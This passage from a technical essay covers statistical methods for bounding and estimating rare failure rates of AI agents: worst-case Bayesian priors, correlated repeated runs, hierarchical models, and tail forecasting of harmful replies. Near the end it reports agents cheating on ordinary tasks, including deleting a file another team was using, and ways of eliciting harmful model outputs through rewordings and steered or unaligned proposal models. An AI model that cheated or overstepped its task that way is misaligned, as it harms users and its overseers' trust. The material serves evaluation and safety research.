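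This makes the lowest possible rate very important. Zhao and colleagues set it at one death in 10¹⁵ miles because tyres and engines can fail even if the software is perfect, but nobody has data that could show which minimum is right. With one death observed and 90% prior confidence, it takes 3.88 billion miles to show that the death rate is below 38% of the human rate, compared with 1.15 billion under a uniform prior. By the same formula, a minimum of one in 10¹² would lower the requirement to 2.2 billion miles, and one in 10¹⁸ would raise it to 5.6 billion.

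The worst-case confidence for the agent is sensitive in the same way. If one of its 3,000 runs had failed, the company's worst-case confidence that p is at most 1 in 1,000 would drop from 99.3% to 64% if p could not be lower than 1 in 100,000. If p could be as low as 1 in 1,000,000, it would drop to 15%. With the same single failure, the uniform prior would give 80%.

The worst-case prior becomes hard to defend when there have been many failures. Zhao and colleagues calculate how many miles a fleet with 43 fatal crashes would need to show that its death rate is at least 20% below the human rate. A uniform prior requires 6.4 billion miles, while CBI requires 78.9 billion, at which point the observed death rate would be one-sixteenth of that threshold. Zhao and colleagues argue that the difference is in the interest of public safety because it avoids hidden optimism in the prior. However, 43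 deaths are enough to estimate the rate reasonably well without relying much on a prior. CBI requires the extra 72 billion miles because its prior puts 90% of the probability on a car so safe that it would almost never have had even one fatal crash.

### Several beliefs at once

Until recently, researchers had mostly worked out the worst prior separately for each combination of belief and question. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (November 2025), Salako and Muhammad gave a general solution for one common question, the chance that the next m runs all succeed. The assessor divides the range from 0 to 1 into any number of intervals and states the probability that p lies in each. The theorem then gives the lowest value of that chance under any prior that fits these statements, whether or not the test had failures.

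The worst prior again puts each interval's probability on a single point. After a clean test, this is the point closest to a critical value of p, the same for all intervals, that is high enough to make failure in the future runs a real risk but low enough that the system could plausibly have passed the test. Intervals below the critical value therefore have their probability at the upper end, and intervals above it at the lower end.

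Salako and Muhammad use the theorem to examine the uniform prior. Under this prior, an assessor needs 4,602 failure-free demands for a 99% chance that the next 46 succeed. They then keep only the probabilities that the prior gives to three ranges of p: below 1 in a million, between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000, and above 1 in 10,000. Under the worst prior that matches these probabilities, the assessor needs 46,861. As the assessor adds finer intervals, the CBI answer converges to the ordinary Bayesian one, so the tenfold difference comes from parts of the uniform prior that an assessor may have adopted without thinking about them. With one failure in the test, the assessor needs 9,229 demands under the uniform prior and 52,320 under the worst one.

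If the assessor states only two intervals, a single failure reduces the guaranteed chance of future success to zero, even after a million successes. The worst prior puts the lower interval's probability on a perfect system, which the failure rules out, and the rest on a system that nearly always fails. Salako and Muhammad reject the complaint that this is too conservative, because the assessor has said nothing that excludes such a system. Their logic is right, but a guarantee of zero doesn't help anyone make a decision. They explain that the assessor can fix this by supplying evidence that the system is very reliable but not perfect, which requires at least three intervals.

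These results assume independent runs. Other versions of CBI relax that assumption, including the one in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022).

### Does it matter that nobody believes the worst prior?

The worst prior can be one that no engineer would hold, such as certainty that an agent's failure rate is either exactly 1 in 10,000 or just over 1 in 1,000. For some questions, it also changes as the test gets longer, so no consistent person could have held it throughout. Salako and Muhammad themselves call these priors "degenerate". They reply that the stated probabilities represent what the assessor believes, and the worst prior only shows how weak a conclusion those probabilities allow.

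This reply works well when the result is good enough. If the company's claim has 99.3% confidence under the least favourable prior, every more realistic prior consistent with its 90% belief gives at least as much, so nobody has to argue about which one is right. The reply works less well when the result is poor. A worst-case confidence of 62% means only that a 10% belief and 3,000 runs are not enough to establish the claim without further assumptions, not that the agent is probably worse than it should be. Strigini and Povyakalo admit that pessimism can make a prediction useless, and they advise anyone with strong reasons for a particular prior to use it. Comparing that result with the worst case then shows how much the conclusion depends on the chosen prior.

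Suppose the company starts from section three's Beta(1, 9999) prior, based on an earlier version's clean runs. Under that prior, p is at most 1 in 10,000 with 63% probability. If the company keeps only that 63% and assumes nothing else about the prior, then after the new test its worst-case confidence that p is at most 1 in 1,000 is 96%. With the full Beta prior, it would be 99.9998%. A regulator who accepts the 63% but distrusts the rest of the prior's shape can still rely on the 96%.

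CBI offers no protection if the stated belief is wrong. The theorems take the 90% as given, and a company that should have said 10% would report 99.3% confidence when its evidence supported only 62%. Bishop and colleagues give two examples of expensively verified software that turned out much worse than its developers must have believed. Early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance of failing to start on each flight, and the first version of the Ariane 5 rocket's control system was certain to destroy the rocket.

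## Repeated runs and related tasks

All the bounds so far assume that the company's 3,000 runs are 3,000 separate pieces of evidence. That is reasonable if every run used a different task, drawn at random from the operational profile. But evaluators often run each task several times, because good tasks take a lot of work to write and a model's replies vary. If the company had only 300 tasks and ran each one ten times, and every attempt at a task ended the same way, 2,700 of the 3,000 runs would add no information about how the agent handles new tasks.

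### The effective number of runs

The intra-task correlation, ρ, is the correlation between the outcomes of two runs of the same task. It is 0 if all tasks carry the same risk and each attempt is a fresh draw, and 1 if all attempts at a task end alike. With m runs per task, correlation multiplies the variance of the observed failure rate by

D = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Survey statisticians call D the design effect. Dividing the number of runs by D gives the effective number of runs, which is the number of independent runs that would be equally informative.

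With ten runs per task and a correlation of 0.5, D is 5.5. The company's 3,000 runs are then equivalent to about 545 independent runs, and the 95% upper bound on p rises from 0.1% to 0.55%. With a correlation of 1, they are equivalent to 300, and the bound is about 1%.

More repeats would not help much. At a correlation of 0.5, even a million attempts at each of the 300 tasks would be worth only about 600 independent runs. If a new task costs no more than another attempt at an old one, the company should run 3,000 different tasks once each.

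### Why a clean test cannot reveal the correlation

The company needs some failures to estimate ρ. Ten failures on the same task would clearly indicate a high correlation, while ten failures on ten different tasks would suggest a low one. If the test has no failures, every run has the same result, so there is no variation to compare within and between tasks.

An agent is also more likely to finish the test without a failure when the correlation is high. An agent with a failure probability of 0.1% has a 5% chance of doing so if its runs are independent, and a 74% chance if all ten attempts at each task have the same outcome. The company therefore has to estimate ρ from other data, perhaps from an earlier version of the agent that did fail. Otherwise it can use the 1% bound, which holds for any correlation within tasks, as long as the 300 tasks are independent draws from the profile.

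### These tasks or all tasks

How much a repeated run helps depends on what the company wants to know. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is performance on a fixed set of questions, while generalized accuracy is performance on all the questions that might have been in the set.

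If the company only cares about its 300 tasks, each repeated run counts as a separate test. The 95% bound on the average failure probability over those tasks is still 0.1%, even if some tasks are much riskier than others, as long as attempts at the same task are independent given that task's own failure probability. The bound for any one task is 26%, because each had only ten runs. The 1% bound applies to the wider population of tasks, which matters to a customer with new tasks.

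Keller and colleagues evaluated 22 language models on three benchmarks. According to *New Report*, NIST's summary of the work, the usual error bar, computed from the spread of scores across questions, was valid for accuracy on the wider population of questions (generalized accuracy) but too wide for accuracy on the benchmark's own questions (benchmark accuracy). Two models can therefore differ clearly on the benchmark without differing clearly on the wider population.

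Keller and colleagues also used generalized linear mixed models, which are regression models that estimate a difficulty for each question. These gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy but required more assumptions. They also separate the variation between questions from the variation between attempts at the same question. A group of AI models averaged about 83% on each of two sets of reasoning questions, one about reading small tables of penguin data and the other about spotting invalid arguments. Results on the penguin questions varied less between attempts at the same question but more between questions. Repeating the penguin questions is therefore less informative about performance on new ones, even though the two sets have the same average score.

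### The beta-binomial model

The beta-binomial model gives each task its own failure probability. It has three steps.

1. Each task's failure probability q comes from a shared Beta(a, b) distribution, whose mean a/(a + b) is the overall failure probability p.
2. Given q, the m attempts at the task are independent, so the number of failures follows a binomial distribution.
3. Averaging over q gives the probability of each possible number of failures on a randomly chosen task.

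The correlation is ρ = 1/(a + b + 1). When a + b is large, all tasks have nearly the same failure probability and ρ is close to 0. When a + b is small, most tasks either almost always succeed or almost always fail, and ρ is close to 1. The chance of no failures in m attempts at one task is

[b/(a + b)] × [(b + 1)/(a + b + 1)] × … × [(b + m − 1)/(a + b + m − 1)].

Raising this probability to the power of 300 gives the chance that the whole test has no failures, and the bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%.

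| Correlation ρ | Effective runs | 95% bound from the design effect | 95% bound from the beta-binomial model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| 0.1 | 1,579 | 0.19% | 0.14% |
| 0.5 | 545 | 0.55% | 0.34% |
| 0.9 | 330 | 0.90% | 0.77% |
| 1 | 300 | 0.99% | 0.99% |

The two bounds differ because the design effect describes the variance of an average, while the bound from a clean test depends on the chance of seeing no failures, which correlation alone does not determine. When ρ is 0.5, the bound is 0.50% if a few tasks each fail half the time, but 0.18% if half of the risk comes from tasks that always fail and the other half is spread evenly over all the other tasks. For rare failures, the design effect gives a slightly higher bound than any of these patterns, so a company that knows the correlation but not the pattern behind it can safely use the design effect.

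Repeated runs of the same task can be strongly correlated in real agents. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), which presents a statistical framework from the UK AI Security Institute, reports results for four models from late 2024 and early 2025 on GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for general assistants. Each model attempted each task ten times at each level of reasoning effort tested, giving 11,650 observations in total. On most tasks the models either passed every attempt or failed every attempt. A beta-binomial model had better estimated predictive accuracy on new data than a binomial one.

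GAIA includes tasks that are far too hard for some of those models, which raises the correlation. An agent that rarely fails may behave differently. Its few failures could come from particular tasks it always gets wrong, or from occasional unlucky replies on tasks it usually gets right. The company's clean test is consistent with both explanations.

### Partial pooling

A hierarchical model extends the beta-binomial model by estimating the shared distribution from the data, usually with a prior on its parameters. Each task's estimate then also uses the results from all the other tasks, which statisticians call partial pooling.

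Suppose the results across many tasks point to a shared distribution of Beta(1, 19), which has a mean failure probability of 5% and carries as much weight as 20 runs. The estimate for a task with 3 failures in 10 runs is then

(1 + 3)/(20 + 10) = 13%,

instead of the observed 30%. A task with no failures in 10 runs gets 3.3% instead of zero. A task with 30 failures in 100 runs has the same observed rate as the task with 3 in 10, but its estimate is 26%, because it has more evidence of its own.

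Estimating each task separately can produce large errors. *Don't Pass@k* gives each question its own uniform prior and then averages the results. For the company, each task with ten clean runs would have an estimated failure probability of 1/12, or 8.3%. The average over all 300 tasks would also be 8.3%, with a 95% interval of about 7.5% to 9.2%. The method would predict 250 failures in another 3,000 runs of these tasks, even though the agent has never failed on any of them.

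A uniform prior on one task is a weak assumption, but independent uniform priors on 300 tasks imply near certainty that the average failure probability is close to 50%. This does not affect the ranking of models, as section two noted, but it makes the method unsuitable for bounding the probability of a rare failure.

A hierarchical model avoids this mistake, but after a test with no failures its result depends heavily on the prior for the correlation. If the company uses the beta-binomial model with uniform priors on both p and ρ, its 95% bound is about 0.60%. The average estimate of ρ also rises from 0.5 to 0.66, although the test contained no evidence about which tasks fail together. This happens only because a test with no failures is more likely when failures are correlated.

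### Pooling across kinds of task

Hierarchical models can also pool results across groups of tasks. Luettgau and colleagues analysed Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results on 1,257 coding questions, of which it got about 47% right, and 6,768 reasoning questions, of which it got about 84% right. A plain average over all the questions is close to the reasoning score because there were more than five times as many reasoning questions. The hierarchical estimate of overall performance was halfway between the coding and reasoning scores.

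Giving the two domains equal weight is not obviously better, since a customer who mostly writes code would get worse results than either average suggests. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues add the missing weights in their method, HIP-LLM. It divides use into domains, such as coding and law, and each domain into subdomains, such as Python and C++. The subdomains within a domain share a Beta distribution with an uncertain mean and strength. An operational profile gives each domain's and subdomain's share of actual use, either as fixed numbers or as probability distributions.

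The method also replaces the single prior with a set of priors. Suppose coding tasks have a mean failure probability of 1%, and the agent has failed 2 of 20 tasks in C++. If the shared distribution has the weight of 10 runs, the estimate for C++ is 7%. If it has the weight of 1,000 runs, the estimate is 1.2%. An assessor who cannot choose between these weights would report a range of 1.2% to 7%.

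HIP-LLM treats domains as independent, so failures in coding do not change the estimate for law. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues justify this by arguing that the two domains rely on different skills. That is plausible for gaps in knowledge, but an agent that tends to ignore instructions or invent sources would probably do so in both. The method also treats the tasks within a subdomain as independent, so an evaluator who runs each task ten times would need to add a layer to the model for the repeated runs.

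### Predicting many attempts from a few

Developers often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. This is useful when someone can easily check the attempts and keep a good one, but it is a poor guide to reliability. Reliability over k attempts at one task is the chance that all of them succeed, written pass^k. An agent that completes a task 70% of the time has a pass@8 of 99.99% but a pass^8 of only 6%.

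*Don't Pass@k* proposes replacing pass@k with the posterior mean success probability and a credible interval, and treating two models as tied when their intervals overlap. The method can also give partial credit by sorting answers into more than two categories. In a comparison of 11 models with 80 attempts per question, its ranking settled after about 44 attempts on one mathematics competition and 27 on another. Rankings by pass@k took about 70 and 49, and often failed to settle on two other competitions. Part of this advantage arises because the reference ranking used the average score over all 80 attempts, and pass@k measures something different.

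Estimating pass^k for a large k seems to require at least k attempts at each task. Raising the observed success rate to the power of k requires fewer attempts, but the result is too optimistic. For example, a system that succeeds at a task 99% of the time has a 95% chance of a perfect score in five attempts. The observed success rate would then be 100%, so this method would predict success for any k, although the actual chance of 60 successes in a row is 55%.

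*Few Trials, Many Metrics* (Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita, 2026) instead fits a shared distribution of success probabilities across tasks and calculates pass^k from it. The distribution is a mixture of up to four Beta distributions, so it can describe a benchmark with separate clusters of easy and hard tasks. The paper tests this method on 104 combinations of model and benchmark, with 80 attempts per task as the reference. When predicting pass^60 from ten attempts per task, the method had an average error of 4.9 percentage points, compared with 12.0 for the shortcut.

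The method works best with many tasks. With five attempts at each of 30 competition problems, its 95% intervals for all 20 models contained the reference value but were 25 to 30 points wide. Once there are at least k attempts per task, Tironi and colleagues recommend counting directly. They tested the method only on reasoning benchmarks, where models fail often. On the company's clean test, the best-fitting curve would put every task at 100% success, so the method would predict that the agent never fails. Section two described the same problem with the normal approximation.

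### Choosing which task to run next

When each run is expensive, evaluators can save money by using the results so far to choose the next task. Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, estimate how many tasks in a fixed set have a success probability above some threshold, such as 95%. They keep a separate Beta posterior for each task and next run the task that they expect to most reduce the uncertainty about that count.

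Suppose every task's success rate starts with a uniform prior. A task with five failures in ten runs almost certainly has a success rate below 95%, so running it again would be wasteful. A task with ten successes in ten runs has only a 43% chance of being above 95%, so it is a good candidate for the next run. It would take 58 runs in total, all successful, to be 95% sure that the task's success rate is above 95%.

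On two agent benchmarks, with 15 and 27 tasks, this method needed 43% to 44% fewer runs on average than spreading runs evenly. It offered little advantage on a set of 100 harmful prompts, because the model treated nearly all of them the same way. The company would have the same problem, because its 300 tasks all have identical records.

An evaluator who uses this method must also avoid reporting the overall share of successful runs, because the method runs uncertain tasks disproportionately often. Kher and colleagues point out that the posterior remains valid however the evaluator chose the runs. But it describes only the tasks in the set, so distributing runs better among 300 tasks cannot replace a larger sample of tasks.

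### Doubting independence itself

Runs of different tasks can be related too. An outage in an outside service can make a series of runs fail, and a file left over from one run can spoil the next. Dependence can also hide failures. An unreliable agent can pass run after run if the test happens to contain only easy tasks or the grader misses a certain kind of mistake.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, bring doubts like these into conservative Bayesian inference. They use a model published by Klotz in 1973, which has two unknowns. One is p, the overall failure probability. The other, λ, is the chance that a failure follows a failure. The chance that a failure follows a success is then (1 − λ)p/(1 − p), which keeps the overall rate at p. The chance of n clean runs is

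(1 − p) × [1 − (1 − λ)p/(1 − p)]^(n − 1).

If λ equals p, the runs are independent and the probability of n clean runs is (1 − p)^n. If λ is 1, all runs end the same way and the probability is 1 − p for any n. An agent with a failure probability of 0.1% would then have a 99.9% chance of completing either 3,000 or 3 million clean runs.

The assessor states a probability φ that the runs are positively correlated, meaning that λ is greater than p. Let θ again be the prior confidence that p is at most ε, and b the bound to be shown. As long as φ is no larger than 1 − θ, the least favourable prior puts all of the doubt on perfectly correlated agents with p just above b. The guaranteed confidence that p is at most b is then very nearly

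θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ − φ)(1 − b)^n + φ(1 − b)].

The last term does not shrink as the test gets longer. The company in section five was 90% sure that p is at most 1 in 10,000 and wanted to show that it is at most 1 in 1,000. The table shows that example with some doubt about independence added.

| Prior probability of positive correlation | Confidence after 3,000 clean runs | After 30,000 | After 100,000 |
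|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.3% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 97.9% | 82% | 0.4% |
| 5% | 92.7% | 47% | 0.1% |

With a 1% doubt, the guaranteed confidence peaks at about 98.1% after 4,400 runs and then falls. By 100,000 runs, an agent that fails independently once in 10,000 runs has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of having had no failures, while an agent whose runs are perfectly correlated has a 99.9% chance.

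Some of this fall is an artefact of the worst-case prior, which excludes any independent agent that fails less than once in 10,000 runs, but a smoother prior does not remove it. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, also by Salako and Zhao, uses full Beta distributions, including one almost identical to the company's Beta(1, 9999). With a target of 1 in 10,000 and a 5% doubt, worst-case confidence again rises to a peak and eventually falls towards zero. Salako and Zhao prove that this happens with any continuous prior on p if the assessor allows any chance of positive correlation.

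Confidence no longer collapses if the system might be perfect. In an example based on a reactor's protection system, Salako and Zhao suppose that an assessor is 70% sure that the software has no faults. Clean tests then always raise confidence that p is at most 1 in 10,000, but doubt about independence puts a ceiling on it of about

0.7/(0.7 + φ).

With a 5% doubt, confidence cannot exceed 93.3%, however many tests the system passes. To reach 95% confidence, the assessor must reduce the doubt to below 3.7%, which passing more tests cannot do.

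If the assessor gives no probability to the system being perfect, even a very small doubt about whether the runs are independent can greatly raise the bound on p. In another of their examples, the assessor's optimistic belief is that p is at most 1 in 100,000, and the system passes 100,000 tests. With independent runs, the 99% bound on p is about 1 in 21,000. A prior probability of only 0.35% that the runs are positively correlated raises the bound to 1 in 10, more than 2,000 times as high.

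A few failures can help the assessor gain confidence, because a system that fails once and then succeeds cannot have perfectly correlated runs. A very long series of later successes can then raise confidence towards certainty, though each additional failure substantially increases the number of successes needed. If the assessor's doubt about independence was at least as strong as their confidence in the system, the guaranteed confidence stays at zero after a few isolated failures, however many successes follow.

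The Klotz model is too simple for many agents. It assumes that each run depends only on the one before, that this dependence never changes, and that all failures are alike. It also does not fit the company's ten attempts at each of 300 tasks well, because it has no break between tasks. It is more useful for showing how much a claim depends on the runs being independent than for describing a test realistically. A company that finds its claim depends heavily on independence can look for specific causes of dependence, for example by resetting the agent's files between runs and checking that the grader can recognise the relevant failures.

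### Cheating in 25 scenarios

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests run by the AI security company Gray Swan, shows how much these distinctions matter for current models. In December 2026 it listed cheating rates for 20 models working as agents on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant of a scenario five times. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in a shared cache deleted a large file that another team was still using.

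OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon had a rate of 8.0%.

Each figure is the average of the rates in 25 scenarios, so GPT-6.2 Astra's rates add up to about 20 percentage points. It could have cheated in about a fifth of its runs in one scenario and never in the other 24, or in a few runs spread over many scenarios. A customer whose work resembles one scenario would need the rate for that scenario.

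Conclusions about scenarios outside the test depend more on how many scenarios were tested than on how many times each was run. Suppose a model never cheated in any of the 25 scenarios, however often Gray Swan repeated them. If the 25 were a random sample from a larger population, the 95% upper bound on the share of scenarios in which the model always cheats would still be 11%. If scenarios in the same environment tend to have the same outcome, the effective sample size is closer to 11 than to 25, and a sample of 11 gives a bound of 24%. Neither bound applies directly, because Gray Swan's researchers wrote the scenarios instead of drawing them at random from real use.

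The large differences between models are still convincing. Even if every run of a scenario ended the same way, the standard error of Gemini 3.8 Flash's 62.8% would be only about 10 percentage points. The standard errors could be about 4 points for Claude Fable 5.2's 4.1% and 5 points for Gemini 4 Neon's 8.0%, so the gap between these two models might not appear in a new set of scenarios. Comparing them scenario by scenario could estimate the gap more precisely, since both were tested on the same scenarios.

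Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, quotes the broader claim that cheating of this kind is a sign of worse trouble when more is at stake. InternetUA cites some evidence for a link, from an August 2026 Anthropic study in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways. But that evidence comes from a separate experiment, and more repeats of the same 25 scenarios would not add to it. To measure the link for a particular model, testers would have to run scenarios with different stakes and compare how often the model cheats in each.

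## Estimating failures too rare to appear in a test

Suppose the company wants to measure its agent's failure probability, not just bound it, and the true value is 1 in 100,000. To bring the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), down to one-tenth of p, or 10⁻⁶, the company needs about

n = 10⁻⁵/(10⁻⁶)² = 10 million runs.

*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) begins with this calculation. About 100 of the ten million runs would fail, and the company would pay for the rest mainly to find those 100.

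Researchers have tried to learn more from each run in two ways. They measure how close successful runs came to failing and extrapolate to the failure rate, or they steer the test towards likely failures and correct the estimate for this bias.

### Elicitation probability

In section one, q(x) was the chance that the system fails on task x. When x is a fixed query and the failure is a particular behaviour, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call this chance the elicitation probability in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. It is the share of the model's answers that would show the behaviour if someone sampled many answers to that query.

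Models have a small chance of replying harmfully to many requests that they appear to handle safely. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five small open models 313 harmful requests, without trying to trick the models. Llama-3.1-8B's default reply was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 replies to each request, the model gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

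With access to a model's internal probabilities, an evaluator can calculate the chance of one exact reply without sampling. A model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the chance of a reply is the product of the chances of its tokens. This calculation takes little compute, but it leaves out every other wording with the same meaning. Repeated sampling covers all the wordings, but it takes many replies to detect a small probability.

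For its database agent, the company could calculate the chance of one particular deletion command at a critical point in each run. It would then have 3,000 different probabilities to work with instead of 3,000 identical successes. If users later send n queries with elicitation probabilities q₁ to qₙ, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)…(1 − qₙ).

A few bad queries often account for most of this risk, so Jones and colleagues mainly forecast the highest elicitation probability among n queries.

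### Extrapolating from the worst queries

Their forecast, the Gumbel-tail method, has four steps.

1. Measure the elicitation probability q of each query in the test.
2. Convert each q to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln q). The score rises with q and spreads out the very small values. It is −2.63 for one in a million, −1.53 for 1 in 100 and 0.37 for one half.
3. Take the ten highest scores, and for each one find the share S of test queries that score at least as high. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of that share, ln S = aψ + b, where a is negative.
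4. For n future queries, find the score that a share 1/n should exceed, ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a, and convert it back to a probability.

On this line, every tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies ln q by the same factor. Suppose 1 in 100 of the company's tasks has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁶, and 1 in 1,000 has one above 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk in size by a third, from −6 to −4. If it keeps shrinking at that rate, it will be −2.67 for the worst of 10,000 tasks (a chance of about 1 in 460) and −1.78 for the worst of 100,000 (about 1 in 60). Both probabilities are far higher than any in the test.

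Small errors in the measured values grow as the forecast extrapolates further. If the second value had been 1 in 30,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the forecast for 100,000 tasks would have been 1 in 310, so a threefold difference in one measurement changes the forecast fivefold.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many independent draws approximately follows one of three families of distribution, and the tail of the Gumbel family is a straight line on this scale. Jones and colleagues chose the Gumbel family partly by analogy with how a language model's average error falls with longer training. The theory does not guarantee that the Gumbel family is right for a given behaviour, or that a test of 1,000 queries is large enough for the tail to be close to straight.

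### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on 19 requests for dangerous information. For each request, a language model wrote 100,000 differently worded queries, and the researchers calculated the probability q that each query would produce a fixed harmful answer. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the two base models behind them, they used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest q among 10,000 to 90,000 others. As a baseline, they fitted a log-normal distribution to −ln q for all the test queries, not just the ten with the highest q.

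| Quantity forecast | Mean error, Gumbel-tail | Mean error, log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The errors are in powers of ten, so 1.7 means a factor of about 50 and 2.4 a factor of about 250. For the highest elicitation probability, 72% of the Gumbel-tail forecasts were within a factor of ten. Since the mean error was 1.7, the other 28% must have been off by a typical factor of at least 2,500. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the baseline.

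The mean error fell from about 2.0 with 100 test queries to 1.3 with 1,000. When the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten.

Most of these forecasts concern one exact answer, which is usually very improbable. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 queries and counted any reply that contained a key piece of the dangerous information. The forecasts for the worst query were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average. Part of the improvement must come from the higher probabilities, which leave less room for error on a logarithmic scale. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

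The forecasts have no uncertainty ranges, and the researchers did not check them beyond 1,000 times the size of the test. The researchers also assume that later queries come from the same distribution as the test queries.

Even if that assumption holds, the tail can contain a problem that the test did not reveal. Suppose 1 in 50,000 tasks contains an unusual file format that makes the agent fail nine times in ten. A test of 1,000 tasks has a 98% chance of including no such file, in which case the ten worst tasks, the fitted line and the forecast would be the same as if the problem did not exist. Yet 100,000 tasks in use would have an 86% chance of including at least one such file.

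### Steering the test and correcting for it

Importance sampling deliberately runs more of the tasks that are likely to fail, then gives each failure less weight. In section one's formula, p = Σ π(x) q(x), π(x) is the share of task x in actual use. Let g(x) be its share in the test. Multiplying and dividing by g(x) gives

p = Σ g(x) × [π(x)/g(x)] × q(x).

The right-hand side is an average over tasks drawn from g, with each failure weighted by π(x)/g(x). We therefore estimate p by adding up the weights of the failed runs and dividing by the total number of runs. If g(x) is above zero wherever the system can fail, this estimate is unbiased, meaning that its expected value is p.

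Suppose 1 in 1,000 of the database agent's tasks involves merging duplicate customer records. The agent destroys a record in 10% of these merges and never fails otherwise, so p is 1 in 10,000. A plain test of 3,000 runs would include only about three merges and would probably show no failures.

If half of the company's 3,000 runs are merges, it will see about 150 failures. Each has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the estimated failure rate is 150 × 0.002/3,000, or 1 in 10,000, with a standard error of about 8% of that rate. Plain sampling would need about 1.6 million runs to be as precise.

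The same identity works for random replies to a single prompt. Here x is a complete reply, and g, called the proposal, is an altered version of the model that fails more often. The weight is the reply's probability under the real model divided by its probability under the proposal. Calculating it requires access to both models' probabilities, which an outside tester often doesn't have.

### Learning where the failures are

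The company in the example knew that merges were dangerous. The cross-entropy method is meant to identify such features from the test itself. Testers run a batch of tasks, identify which features are common among the failures, sample tasks with those features more often, and repeat.

Kim and colleagues applied it to school mathematics problems, varying the names and numbers in nine templates to make about 100,000 versions of each. They tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, gpt-oss-20b with low reasoning effort, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Each system answered each question several times, and a wrong majority answer counted as a failure.

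The failures were highly clustered. On one template, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures involved the fraction 2/7. After ten rounds of learning, the method mixed the learned sampling distribution with the original so that no version of a problem became too unlikely to appear.

In the best case, which was an outlier, this method needed 156 times fewer runs than plain sampling for an equally narrow 99% interval. With the same mixing setting, the median saving across 52 combinations of model, template and number of votes was just under threefold, and the saving was less than twofold in 18 of them. Savings tended to be larger when failures were rarer and when more votes filtered out random slips, leaving the mistakes that a model makes consistently.

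Kim and colleagues checked the intervals against reference rates computed from a billion votes, which they resampled from stored answers. They reported savings only for settings whose intervals contained the reference rate in at least 98 of 100 repeated samples. An evaluator who doesn't already know the reference rate can't select settings this way.

The method also needs observed failures. If the first batch contains none, the sampling distribution does not change, and the next batch is more plain testing. Some combinations of model and template produced no failures. For these, Kim and colleagues fell back on the exact binomial bound, which was 5.3 in a million for a million votes without a failure. Most of the failure rates they measured were well above 1 in 100,000, despite the "five nines" in the paper's title.

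Angell and colleagues build a proposal distribution for random replies by adding a fixed direction to the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. This makes harmful replies more common. To keep the importance weights from becoming extreme, they blend the altered model with the original or switch back to the original after the first few tokens. Their estimates matched those from plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer replies, and 500 replies were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

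The reference values came from 10,000 plain replies per request, which is too few to check the rarest cases. The comparison also left out requests whose plain sample contained no harmful reply. A request with a true probability of 1 in 100,000 would therefore be included only if a harmful reply happened to appear in its sample, and its reference value would then be at least ten times too high.

The probabilities also changed greatly with wording. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 harmless-looking rewordings of each of 309 requests, and one rewording raised Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful reply from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. They then used a random 30% of the 7,725 rewordings to predict the worst cases among the other 70%, with good results. But a random split almost always puts rewordings of the same request on both sides, so it tests whether the method can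 predict results for new wordings of familiar requests, which is easier than predicting results for new requests.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, achieved much larger gains in efficiency by training the proposal. They adjust the model's weights to make the event more common, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. They tested the method on GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma-2 model, using more than 300 events with probabilities as low as one in a billion, all of which had independent reference values. For one family of events with probabilities below 1 in 10 million, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, counting the computation used for training.

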